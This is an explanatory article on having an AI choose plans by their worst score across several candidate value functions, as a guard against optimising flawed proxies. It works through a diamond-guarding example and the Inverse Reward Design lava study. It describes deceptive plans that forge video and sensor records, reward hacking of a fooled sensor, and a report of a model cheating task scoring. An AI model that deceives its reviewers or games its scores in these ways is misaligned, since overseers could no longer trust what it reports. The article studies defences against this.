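# Choosing plans by their worst score across several plausible human value functions

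## The worst-case rule and the problem it is meant to solve

The worst-case rule is a proposed way for an artificial intelligence (AI) system to choose among plans when nobody can write down exactly what people value. The system scores every plan by several guesses at human values and chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. Decision theorists call this maximin. The rule is attractive because nobody has to say which guess is right. An AI that searches hard for the best score on a single imperfect guess tends to find plans that exploit the guess's mistakes, and the rule is meant to address this problem.

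A *value function* is a rule that gives each plan or outcome a number for how good it is. A *plan* is any course of action the AI could take, from a single move to a strategy lasting years. *Search* means generating plans, scoring them and keeping the best. *Search pressure* is how many plans the AI considers before choosing one, and how unusual they are. The analysis assumes a *true value function*, which scores plans as the people concerned would if they fully understood them. Nobody can give the AI this function, so it instead gets a *proxy*, a value function that someone can write down or train and that agrees with the true one in familiar cases.

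A proxy may ignore some of what matters, give the right things the wrong weights, or track something that is only correlated with what matters. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, concentrates on the first case and gives a small example. The true value of a situation is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. The best possible mix is about 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. Suppose the proxy counts only happiness, because beauty is hard to measure. Starting from 3 of each (true value 6), an optimiser moves resources out of beauty until none is left. The proxy score rises throughout, from 3 to about 4.25, and the true value ends at about 4.25 as well, lower than where it started.

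From a poorer starting point, with 2 of each, the same optimiser ends in the same place, and people are slightly better off than before, at 4.25 against 4. So a flawed proxy does not always do harm. The amount of harm depends on the starting point and on how much of the unmeasured good there is to sacrifice. In general, though, in this model, which Neth takes from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, every feature the proxy omits has fallen to its lowest possible level once the proxy reaches its maximum, because any resources still going to that feature could have raised the proxy score.

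### The optimiser's curse

Even an unbiased proxy, meaning one whose errors average out to zero, can mislead someone who uses it to choose the best option. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if a decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both.

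The proof takes one line. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Write V for estimates and μ for true values. Then

V(a) − μ(a) ≥ V(a) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The left-hand inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the right-hand because a's estimate is at least as high as b's. The truly best option, b, is the same whatever the errors are, and its estimate is unbiased, so the last expression averages zero over the possible errors. The first expression, the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its true value, therefore averages zero or more.

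*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. With two options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, with three by 0.85, and with ten by 1.54. The overestimate is smaller when the options differ in value, because the choice then depends more on true value and less on error. It is also smaller when errors are positively correlated across options, because an error shared by every estimate doesn't affect which option is chosen.

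Taken alone, this result is about disappointment. In the example with equal options, the decision maker expects too much from the choice but loses nothing by it. With normal errors the gap also grows slowly, so even a search over a million equally good plans would overrate its winner by only a little under five standard deviations. The outcome can be much worse when a few plans carry errors far larger than the rest. Suppose ordinary plans are worth between 0 and 5 and their proxy scores are off by a point or so, while one plan in a million is a harmful fake with a proxy score of 20. A search over ten plans will almost certainly include no fakes. A search over ten million will include about ten and will pick one of them. Both searches use the same proxy and differ only in how many plans they cover, so a proxy's good record on ordinary plans is weak evidence about the plan that a powerful search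 returns.

A *deceptive plan* is a fake of this sort. It scores well by making things look good to whoever or whatever judges it, but it is bad by the true value function. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person about 11.3 hours, if attempts to cheat the scoring count as failures. If they count as successes, the estimate rises to more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust.

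Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth, so that surprisingly high estimates come down the most. If the prior and the model of the errors are right, the expected disappointment disappears. But when the options share one prior and their estimates are equally noisy, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards the prior mean, so the ranking and the choice stay the same. To demote the fakes, the analyst would have to know that their scores deserve less trust than other scores, which requires already having some way to recognise fakes. Ben-Haim raises the more general difficulty that the analyst has to get the probability distributions from somewhere. It is hard to see where an analyst could get them for a proxy's errors on plans that no human has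 ever thought of.

### Taking the lowest score

The worst-case rule does without those probabilities. It starts from a *candidate set*, a list of value functions u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, each of which might plausibly be the right one, or near enough to it to catch the plans that matter. For every plan p the AI computes all n scores and keeps only the smallest. It then chooses

p* = the plan p that maximises minᵢ uᵢ(p).

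In a thought experiment that the Alignment Research Center, a research group, published in 2021, an AI has to guard a diamond. This example borrows that setting and uses illustrative numbers. Candidate u₁ scores what human reviewers see on the security video, u₂ scores the readings of the vault's sensors, and u₃ scores where the diamond actually is. The AI can do nothing, which every candidate scores as zero; guard the diamond honestly; or feed false footage to the cameras and false readings to the sensors, and let the diamond go.

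| Plan | u₁ (video) | u₂ (sensors) | u₃ (diamond's location) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard honestly | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.33 | 6 |
| Fake the video and sensors | 12 | 12 | −3 | 7 | −3 |

The fake outscores honest guarding on u₁ and u₂ because a fabricated record can be cleaner than a real one. Real footage has shadows and blind spots, and real sensors drift. An AI that maximises the average of the three scores picks the fake, which averages 7 against 6.33 for honest guarding. An AI that follows the worst-case rule picks honest guarding, because its worst score is 6 and the fake's is −3.

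Giving u₃ more weight would fix the average in this example. If the other two candidates split the remaining weight equally, honest guarding wins once u₃'s weight exceeds about 0.38. But if the search finds a more elaborate forgery that scores 100 on both video and sensors, with the diamond still gone, u₃ needs a weight above 0.91. An average lets a gain on one candidate offset a loss on another, so if scores on u₁ and u₂ have no upper limit, a strong enough search can find a fake that beats honest guarding at any fixed weight below 1. Under the minimum, a fake that scores a million on u₁ and u₂ still scores −3, and it can improve only by scoring higher on u₃, which here means keeping the diamond.

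A low score from any one candidate can therefore rule out a plan, even if that candidate is mistaken. Suppose a fourth plan, an honest one with better locks, scores 10, 10 and 5. Its average is 8.33, well above that of ordinary guarding, but the rule rejects it because its lowest score, 5, is less than 6. If u₃ scores the plan too low, perhaps because the new locks make the diamond's position harder to confirm, people lose a real improvement. The rule gives up some value on good plans to protect against bad ones, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the bad plans are and how likely the search is to find them.

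The protection also depends on which candidates are in the set. Without u₃, the minimum for honest guarding is still 6, but the minimum for the fake rises from −3 to 12, so the worst-case rule picks the fake, just as the average does. The two remaining candidates both score the vault using records that the AI can forge, so they make a *shared error*, the same mistake about the same plan. Adding a second camera angle, or ten more, would not help if the AI can forge those too, because the number of candidates matters much less than whether they fail on different plans. The set no longer has *veto coverage*, the condition that every plan unacceptable under the true value function gets a low score from at least one candidate.

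The example also favors the rule by assuming a function that scores where the diamond is. In practice, any such function has to infer the location from evidence, which a deceptive plan corrupts. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner doubts that designers should make an AI search for whatever its graders score highest at all, however many graders there are.

### Origins

Worst-case choice is much older than the worry about AI, and Abraham Wald made it a foundation of statistical decision theory in the 1940s. A statistician choosing a procedure does not know the true state of the world and may have no good grounds for assigning probabilities to the possibilities. Wald's minimax rule selects the procedure whose greatest expected loss, across all the states considered possible, is smallest. Minimax is the same rule as maximin, with losses written as negative values. Economists often call the circumstances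 that call for it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty to which nobody can attach odds. Ben-Haim applies a related idea to the optimiser's curse. Instead of using a probability distribution, he puts a widening band of possible true values around each estimate and chooses the option whose worst value stays acceptable over the widest band.

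So far, the unknown has been a fact about the world, and the decision maker's values have been given. In April 2015, after visiting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, Jessica Taylor proposed applying the rule to the values themselves by treating the AI's utility function as the unknown. The AI has a set of possible utility functions, with no probabilities attached, and chooses the policy (a rule for acting on whatever it observes) that maximises the lowest expected utility across the set. Taylor wanted a low-impact AI that would not make things worse by any of the functions, so she set every function to zero at the expected result of the AI shutting down. The AI would then act only where no function gave a negative expected utility.

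Taylor noted that an agent of this kind departs from standard expected-utility theory. Suppose one option scores 5 on the first of two candidate value functions and 0 on the second, while another option scores 0 and 5. Each option has a minimum score of 0. A coin toss between them has an expected score of 2.5 on both candidates, so the agent strictly prefers tossing the coin to taking either option. An agent that maximised the expectation of a single utility function could not have that preference, because a mixture of two options is worth no more to it than the better of the two. Some decision theorists would call the preference irrational, but it can also be read as ordinary hedging by an agent that does not know which value function it should use.

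In Taylor's proposal, as in the diamond example, the candidates are rival guesses about one set of values. A minimum over different people's values uses the same formula but treats each function as correct for somebody, so a low score is a real loss to that person and not just a warning that a guess may be wrong. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* applies a minimum to differences among people. Its method generates several chatbot responses and chooses the one with the highest worst-case reward across criteria such as harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness, because users weigh those criteria differently and developers seldom know the weights.

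## What the minimum guarantees without knowing the true value function

The worst-case rule guarantees a minimum true value for the plan it selects, provided that one of the candidate value functions is the true one. The AI can compute this minimum without knowing which candidate that is. Let v be the true value function and m(p) the lowest score that any candidate gives plan p. Suppose v is the candidate uₖ for some unknown k, and all the candidates use the same scale, so that a 6 from one means as much as a 6 from another. Then v(p) is at least m(p).

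1. The smallest number in a list is never larger than any other number in it, so v(p) = uₖ(p) ≥ m(p) for every plan p.
2. The chosen plan p* has the highest minimum of all the plans in the search, so m(p*) ≥ m(q) for any other plan q in the search.
3. Together these give v(p*) ≥ m(p*) ≥ m(q).

So if engineers know a safe plan q and include it in the search, the chosen plan's true value is at least q's minimum score. In the diamond example, honest guarding has a minimum score of 6, so the chosen plan is worth at least 6 whichever of the three candidates is the true function.

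This bound holds however many plans the optimiser searches. The optimiser's curse depends on overestimates, and a minimum over a set that contains v never exceeds the true value. A wider search can only raise m(p*), the guaranteed lower bound on the chosen plan's true value.

However, the bound refers to q's minimum score, and q's true value may be higher. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two routes across a grid. An expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under reward function A and 70 under reward function B. The bottom route earns 90 under both. If experts may fall up to 25 points short of the best possible score, the expert's choice is consistent with either function. The worst-case rule selects the bottom route, which raises the minimum from 70 to 90. But if A is the true function, the bottom route earns 10 points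 less than the expert's.

Apprenticeship learning, which trains a system to do at least as well as a demonstrator, would stay on the top route. It also uses a worst-case argument, but takes the minimum over the differences uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q), where q is now the expert's behaviour. If the smallest difference is at least zero and v is in the set, then v(p) ≥ v(q). *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) states this result in terms of costs. Copying the expert makes every difference zero, so some policy always meets the condition. *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2008) gives an algorithm that comes close to the expert's performance and may do substantially better.

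The candidate set can be infinite. Huang and colleagues treat reward as a weighted sum of known features of a situation, and they include every weighting, usually infinitely many, under which the expert scores within a fixed margin of the best possible score. Their method looks for the largest number z such that some policy scores at least z under all of these weightings, and z is the floor in the proof above. They show that an algorithm can find z in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, if another algorithm can solve ordinary planning with one known reward function in polynomial time.

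### When no candidate is exactly right

The minimum score is still a lower bound on v if v is a weighted average of the candidates, because an average is never below the smallest number in it. Three candidates for video, sensors and location therefore also cover every way of weighting those concerns against each other. Classic apprenticeship algorithms use this by assuming that the true cost combines a few known basis functions, and they lose the guarantee when that assumption is false.

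Now suppose v is neither in the set nor an average of its members. A slightly lower floor survives if at least one candidate does not overrate the chosen plan by much. Let uⱼ be a candidate with uⱼ(p*) ≤ v(p*) + e. Then

v(p*) ≥ uⱼ(p*) − e ≥ m(p*) − e ≥ m(q) − e.

Only overrating by candidate j matters here. The inequality still holds if candidate j scores the plan ten points too low and the other candidates score it a million points too high.

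The candidate j can also differ from plan to plan. Suppose u₃ is based on the location of a radio tag attached to the diamond. If a thief pulls off the tag and leaves it in the vault, u₃ is too high, but the video shows an empty stand and u₁ is low. If the thief instead forges the footage and leaves the tag on, u₁ is too high, but u₃ is low. The minimum is therefore low for both plans, even though neither candidate is reliable on both. Because nobody knows beforehand which plan the search will return, the limit e has to hold for every plan in the search, and a small average error on familiar plans isn't enough.

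*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes another guarantee, under which a learned policy performs about as well as an expert even if the system inferred the wrong reward function. If the policy's expected feature totals lie within ε of the expert's, the two policies' scores differ by at most ε under every set of reward weights whose length is at most 1. The guarantee depends on staying close to the expert, so it doesn't protect a plan that departs far from anything an expert has done.

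### Veto coverage

In his essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski argued that Bayesian methods usually need realisability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. John Maxwell proposed a condition in a comment that does not require numerical accuracy. The set of models need not include people's real preferences if, "for any veto that our actual preferences would make", some model in the set produces the same veto. Demski thought it possible to formalise an argument of this kind.

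A plan p is acceptable if v(p) ≥ t, where t is a fixed threshold. Let a be an acceptable plan in the search. A candidate vetoes a plan if it gives the plan a score below m(a). The candidate set has veto coverage if each unacceptable plan gets a veto from at least one candidate.

Suppose the rule chose an unacceptable plan p*. Some candidate value function would score p* below m(a), so m(p*) would be less than m(a). But the rule chooses the plan with the highest minimum, so it would not have chosen p*. The chosen plan is therefore acceptable.

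The cutoff is m(a), which can differ from both zero and t. When the search includes honest guarding, a fake that scores 12, 12 and 5.9 loses because 5.9 is below 6. A fake that scores 12, 12 and 7 wins, even though u₃ rates it well below the other two candidates. Any acceptable plan can serve as a, so the condition is easiest to meet using the one with the highest minimum. For that plan the condition is also necessary, apart from ties, because if some unacceptable plan has a higher minimum than every acceptable plan, the rule will choose an unacceptable plan.

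If for every bad plan some candidate overrates it by at most e, then every bad plan has a minimum below t + e. The error version therefore implies coverage when some acceptable plan has a minimum of at least t + e.

Including v in the set is not enough for coverage. Suppose t is 5, a good plan scores 6 on the true function but 2 on a mistaken candidate, and a bad plan scores 4 on both. The rule picks the bad plan. The basic guarantee still holds, since the bad plan's true score of 4 is above the good plan's minimum of 2, but the choice is unacceptable because 4 is below t. Adding a candidate that underrates good plans can therefore let bad plans through and make a set lose the coverage it had.

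Doing nothing avoids this difficulty if it is acceptable and every candidate scores it as zero. Its minimum score, m(a), is then always zero, so coverage requires only that each unacceptable plan get a negative score from at least one candidate. Adding more candidates cannot undo that coverage, but it can give every other plan a negative score too, in which case the AI does nothing.

### Why an average gives no such floor

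The average picked the fake in the diamond example because gains on video and sensors outweighed the lost diamond. Without a cap on scores, nothing limits the loss that such gains can offset. With a cap, an average does have a floor, but usually a very low one. Give the true function weight w, and suppose no candidate can score any plan above B. Write A(q) for the average score of a known safe plan q. The plan p* with the highest average has an average of at least A(q), and the other candidates can contribute at most (1 − w)B to it, so

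v(p*) ≥ [A(q) − (1 − w)B] / w.

Suppose three value functions have equal weights, scores are capped at 100, and honest guarding averages 6.33. A plan chosen for its average could then score as low as −181 under one of the functions. The worst-case rule guarantees a score of at least 6 under every function, whatever the cap.

Demski reaches a similar result in his essay by asking how much weight the true function needs. His first-pass answer is more than one half. If every function runs from 0 to 1 and some plan scores 1 on the true function, the formula gives a floor of 2 − 1/w, where w is the true function's weight. The floor is 0 at a weight of one half, which is no protection, and only 0.33 at a weight of 0.6. Designers who could justify giving one function more than half the weight would already have a good idea which function was right.

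Demski accepts that this is a worst case. Plausible candidates generalise from the same data about people, so it should be somewhat hard to satisfy most of them while badly failing one, though he doubts that this helps enough. The researcher Stuart Armstrong replied that the calculation also assumes a true value that rises and falls roughly in proportion to resources. If the true value drops steeply when something essential disappears, an average will protect that thing. The diamond example partly supports this, because if u₃ scored the theft at −30, the fake would average −2 and lose. But a fake that scored 100 on both video and sensors would average about 57 and win again, so someone has to set the penalty higher than any gain the search can find elsewhere.

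Armstrong makes a broader case for averaging in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He argues that anyone who takes a minimum should have a reason to expect it to work, and can build that reason into a weighted average, which can then trade safety against other gains. The minimum ignores such trade-offs. Suppose one plan scores −1 and 1,000 on two candidate value functions and another scores −0.999 and 0. The worst-case rule picks the second plan, giving up 1,000 points on one candidate to gain 0.001 points on the other, and it would do the same however large the loss.

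A commenter on Armstrong's essay replied that a worst-case calculation makes sense when an opponent chooses the unknowns, as when someone lays landmines where a driver is most likely to hit them. Powerful search creates a similar problem without hostile intent, because it picks out plans that scoring errors make look better than they are. Armstrong's argument is sound if designers can express their reason for caution as a penalty or a cap. But if forgeable records can add to a plan's score without limit, no finite penalty is large enough to offset them.

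In *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Demski objects that a probability distribution over value functions only moves the problem to getting the distribution right, and brings "no new formal guarantees". He discusses a prediction method that gives an answer only when its leading hypotheses closely agree. One good hypothesis among a hundred, however low its weight, is then enough to block a wrong answer from the other ninety-nine. The bad hypotheses can also block the good one's answers by disagreeing with it. Similarly, under the worst-case rule, one accurate value function can block a bad plan by giving it a low score, but inaccurate ones can block a good plan in the same way.

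### Honest, good and checkable plans

None of these guarantees ensures that the chosen plan is honest. Suppose the AI guards the diamond well but also forges an hour of footage to hide a camera failure. If this plan scores 8, 8 and 6.5, the rule prefers it to honest guarding, because its minimum is 6.5 and that of honest guarding is 6. The diamond is safe, and if u₃ is the true function, the plan's true value is no lower than its minimum score, but the reviewers have still been deceived. The rule excludes deception only if at least one candidate function scores the deception or its consequences low enough.

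Nor does the floor have to be high. If doing nothing is the only plan known to be safe, the guarantee is merely that the chosen plan is no worse than doing nothing. Getting close to the best plan takes an additional assumption. Let b be the truly best plan, and suppose no candidate underrates it by more than d. Then m(b) ≥ v(b) − d, and so

v(p*) ≥ m(p*) − e ≥ m(b) − e ≥ v(b) − d − e.

Safety requires that, for each dangerous plan, at least one candidate value function does not overrate it. A nearly optimal choice also requires every candidate to recognise that the plan b is good. A larger, more varied set of candidates therefore makes safety easier to achieve but near-optimality harder.

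Engineers also cannot verify the conditions from the scores alone. They can compute m(p*), but e and veto coverage both depend on v. They can show that coverage fails by finding a plan that people recognise as bad but every candidate scores highly. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that coverage holds, because the search may reach plans that no one has considered or would know how to judge.

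### Is coverage easier than finding the true function?

A value function can describe human values poorly and still be good at catching particular harms. One that counted only how many people were alive would be useless for running a hospital or a school, but it would give a low score to a plan that killed everyone. People who disagree about the best future often agree about which futures are terrible. Paul Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that an AI does not need a particularly accurate model of someone's preferences to predict that they don't want to be lied to. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads a person than to devise a plan that misleads them strategically. Armstrong adds in his reply to Demski that designers do not need to foresee every future problem if they can define something that will detect a problem when it arises.

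Christiano limits his claim mostly to situations like those in training and sets aside whether the predictor stays reliable elsewhere. But coverage must hold for every bad plan the search can reach. A strong search can reach very many, and the plans that matter most for coverage are often unlike anything in training.

A test that only requires some candidate to object to each bad plan is also too easy to pass. If doing nothing is acceptable, a single candidate that gives −1 to every other plan achieves coverage, but it makes the AI useless. Designers want a set in which every bad plan gets a low score from some candidate and at least one useful plan gets a high enough score from all of them. This requires less than ranking every plan correctly, but much more than listing things people object to.

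Missing variables are a harder problem. Armstrong describes an AI whose target depends only on world economic output and human survival. A thousand candidates built from those two quantities would all give high scores to a rich, populous and miserable world. Huang and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, since it can carry over to a new environment only if both environments share the features on which reward depends.

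A commenter on Demski's robustness essay doubted that specifying the adversaries a system should withstand is much easier than specifying the value functions it should be uncertain about. This doubt is weakest for harms people can already name, such as theft, injury or a disabled off-switch, because a crude candidate value function can cover each one without settling what people value overall. If a harm depends on a value nobody has thought to include, designers would have to discover that value before they could write either the true function or a candidate that rules out the harmful plan.

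## A complete small example: the robot that meets lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the worst-case rule to a robot whose designer left something out of its reward function. The study is old for AI research and its worlds are tiny, but it covers the whole procedure, from producing the candidate reward functions to testing the robot's choices.

In the study's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot meets lava. Alice's function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises the function will drive into the lava if the shortest way to the target crosses it.

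Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's function as evidence about the reward she intends. The function is good evidence about grass and dirt, which she had in mind, but no evidence about lava, because a function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same driving in every world she considered. *Inverse reward design* is the problem of inferring which functions a designer may have meant from the one she wrote. The older problem of *inverse reinforcement learning* is to infer a reward function from behaviour.

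### From one written reward to many candidates

The robot moves on a grid, and the reward for a route is a weighted sum. Write φ(ξ) for the list of terrain counts on route ξ (so many cells of dirt, so many of grass) and w for the list of weights. The reward is w·φ(ξ), each count times its weight, added up. Alice's written weights are w̃ and the weights she intends are w*. The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a reward function to the extent that it produces behaviour she truly values in the training world, the world she has in mind while writing. In symbols,

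P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

where M̃ is the training world and the average E runs over the routes the robot would take there if it followed w̃. The probability of writing w̃ therefore grows exponentially with the intended reward that w̃ earns in training. The number β stands for Alice's skill. At β = 0 she picks reward functions at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks one that works well. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get a probability, one divides by the sum of the same expression over every function she could have written.

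Some invented numbers show how this works. The robot gets 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each dirt cell it crosses. The training map offers a route over six cells of dirt and a shortcut over four cells of grass. Alice can write function A, which sends the robot over the dirt, or function B, which sends it over the grass. If she wants the robot to lose 2 points per grass cell, the dirt route is worth 4 to her and the shortcut 2, so with β = 1 the chance that she writes A is e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 88%. If she wants it to lose only 1 point per grass cell, the shortcut is worth 6 and the chance of A falls to 12%. If the robot starts out treating the two grass penalties as equally likely, it should assign 88% probability to the higher one after Alice writes A.

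The hypothesis that grass is worth −2 can be split into three versions, in which each lava cell is worth −10, 0 or +10. No route on the training map crosses lava, so under all three versions the dirt route is worth 4, the shortcut is worth 2, and Alice has an 88% chance of writing A. Her choice is therefore no evidence for one version over another. The same is true of any other lava weight, because the weight is multiplied by zero lava cells on every training route. Reading her function leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged, provided those beliefs did not tie lava's weight to the other weights.

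This argument works only if the robot is right about what the training world contained. If it wrongly believed that Alice's map had a shortcut across lava, it would take her failure to penalise lava as evidence that she didn't mind it.

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a *posterior*, a probability for each list of intended weights after seeing what Alice wrote:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

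Here P(w*) is the prior, the probability of w* before the robot sees Alice's function, and φ̃ is the list of average terrain counts on the robot's training routes under w̃. Z(w*) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward function Alice could have written. Dividing by it stops the robot from favouring weights merely because they give every route a high score.

Z also takes the most computation, because each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do with that reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums the terms for a finite random sample of reward functions. The other integrates over routes instead of reward functions. In effect, the second method runs inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training.

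### Planning against the worst sample

The robot draws a finite set of candidate weight lists w₁, …, wₙ from the posterior and chooses a route by the worst-case rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues decided against maximising expected reward because averaging over the candidates leads to the same choice as planning with their average weights, and so ignores how much the candidates disagree.

Suppose that on a new map the robot can reach the target by crossing three cells of dirt and two of lava, or by a detour over eight cells of dirt.

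| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −13 | 7 | 27 | 7 | −13 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Alice's own function gives lava a value of zero, so a robot that follows it literally scores crossing the lava at 7 and the detour at 2, and it crosses. A robot that averages the scores across the plausible value functions also crosses, but one that compares plans by their worst score takes the detour.

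The sample has veto coverage here because one candidate scores the crossing below the detour's worst score. Any sampled lava weight below −2.5 would be enough. If lava weights are drawn uniformly from −10 to +10, each draw has a 37.5% chance of falling below −2.5, and all ten draws would miss about 1% of the time.

The robot also becomes more cautious as the sample grows. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out that the minimum over a sample falls around a low percentile of the distribution of scores, a measure of risk called value at risk. With nine independent draws, the lowest score lies on average at the 10th percentile, and with 99 draws at the 1st. The method still uses probabilities to select which candidates enter the set, but a low score from any candidate in the set can rule out a route, however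 improbable that candidate was.

### Two design choices

In an appendix, the 2017 study compares six versions of the planner, one for each combination of two ways to take the minimum and three ways to set the scores' zero point.

A planner can take the minimum once for the whole route, or *trajectory*, and maximise

minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

Or it can take a separate minimum at every step and maximise the total,

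Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the cell the robot occupies at step t. The per-step version is more cautious because a different candidate can set the minimum at each step. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, which is also unfamiliar. One candidate scores lava at −10 and ice at +9, and another scores lava at +8 and ice at −10. The totals for the route are −1 and −2, so the whole-route minimum is −2. The per-step minimum is −10 for each cell, or −20 in all.

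Per-step minima kept the robot off the lava much more reliably than whole-route minima did, and this choice made the biggest difference in the comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this happened because their inference was approximate. With per-step minima, the sample needs only one candidate per terrain type that gives that type a low score, whereas with a whole-route minimum, a single candidate has to give every type a low score. If half the candidates give any particular terrain a low score, independently of the other terrains, only about 3% give low scores to all of five terrains, and a small sample may well contain none. If this explanation is right, the per-step rule compensates for poor sampling, and its advantage should shrink as the sampling improves.

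The second choice is the reference point, a plan or state that every candidate scores as zero. It is easy to overlook because planners that maximise one reward function, or an average of several, don't need one. Suppose a programmer records lava as the number of lava cells minus ten, which makes it −8 on the crossing and −10 on the detour. Under any single candidate, both routes' scores shift by the same amount, so those planners choose as before. But the shift differs between candidates. The crossing now scores 87, 7 and −73, and the detour scores 102, 2 and −98. The crossing has the higher minimum, so a robot that chooses by worst score drives into the lava.

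Better inference about Alice's intentions would not help a robot tell such encodings apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features of the training world leaves the posterior unchanged. They instead subtract a number cᵢ from all of candidate i's scores, so that every candidate gives the same score to a common reference, and they tried three such references.

The simplest is the robot's starting state. If every candidate scores it as zero, the robot tends to stay put when the candidates disagree strongly about everything else. Another is the average terrain counts from training, so that cᵢ = wᵢ·φ̃. The robot then falls back on routes that resemble those it would have taken in training. This is the comparison that apprenticeship learning makes between a plan and an expert's behaviour, with the robot's own training behaviour in the expert's place. The last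 reference is the whole range of possible routes, with

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ.

Under this reference, a route does well if it compares favourably with the alternatives under every candidate.

The training counts worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. Lava was new, but the robot could usually still find a route similar to one available in training. The researchers expected the best reference to depend on the situation, and a different one could well work better in a test world with no such route.

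### Four tests

For the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated random maps on which neighbouring cells tend to match. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared a robot that maximised the written reward literally with robots that used inverse reward design, one for each approximation of Z, by measuring the share of runs in which each robot touched lava. The experiment had four conditions.

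The first, on side effects, followed Alice's story. The robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain, including lava, but its reward was written for a world without lava. The reasoning above about lava weights applies directly.

The second modelled *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward by exploiting a measurement that no longer matches what it was supposed to measure. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In the version in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, Alice's reward used only the sensor that lava fools, so a literal robot may head for the lava. But a reward function that put the same weights on the other sensor would have led to the same behaviour in training, so it is just as likely to be the one she meant. In the running example, a lava cell would score 10 under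 one candidate and −2 under the other, while the real target would score 10 under both. The worst-case robot therefore goes to the real target, where the sensors agree. If lava fooled both sensors, the candidates would share the error of scoring it like the target.

The other two conditions removed the indicators. The robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution that differed between terrains. The intended rewards for familiar terrain were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers took 1,000 examples of familiar terrain and fitted a linear function from the 50 numbers to those rewards. In the classifier condition, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to its labels. In both conditions, the written reward of a lava cell is more or less arbitrary.

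Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both of the simpler conditions. The results with raw observations were much the same, even though neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. Many reward functions fit the training behaviour equally well, and some of them happen to penalise the numbers that lava produces, which is enough to make a worst-case planner avoid it. The study shows its results in bar charts without printed values, so they are easier to use as a ranking than as measurements.

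Every method did much worse in the classifier condition. The classifier has only three labels, so it must label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. On a map with many lava cells, there is a fair chance that it labels at least one of them as a target, which gives the literal robot a reason to go there. Inverse reward design did worse because it inferred the reward from training behaviour that was planned using the classifier's labels. It had to find a linear function of the 50 numbers that matched this behaviour, and estimate how uncertain that function was, even though the labels are not a linear function of the numbers.

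The evidence from all four conditions is fairly narrow. The measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score, although the example routes do reach the target. The researchers also chose their planner by comparing the six versions on the side-effect and reward-hacking set-ups, which probably inflates the results in those two conditions. No real designer wrote the rewards, which were random in the simpler conditions and supplied by the researchers in the others. One reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, called the test worlds "simple toy MDPs" (Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step planning) and wanted to see a realistic task with a reward from a person. Another reviewer asked how the robot should get its prior.

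### Limits and later work

The prior matters because the method can only draw candidates to which the prior gives some weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design will not perform well unless the prior includes the true reward function or a reasonable approximation to it. They also call the restriction to linear rewards a key limit. If the robot saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. This is a form of the missing-variables problem in which the information is present but the linear candidates cannot use it.

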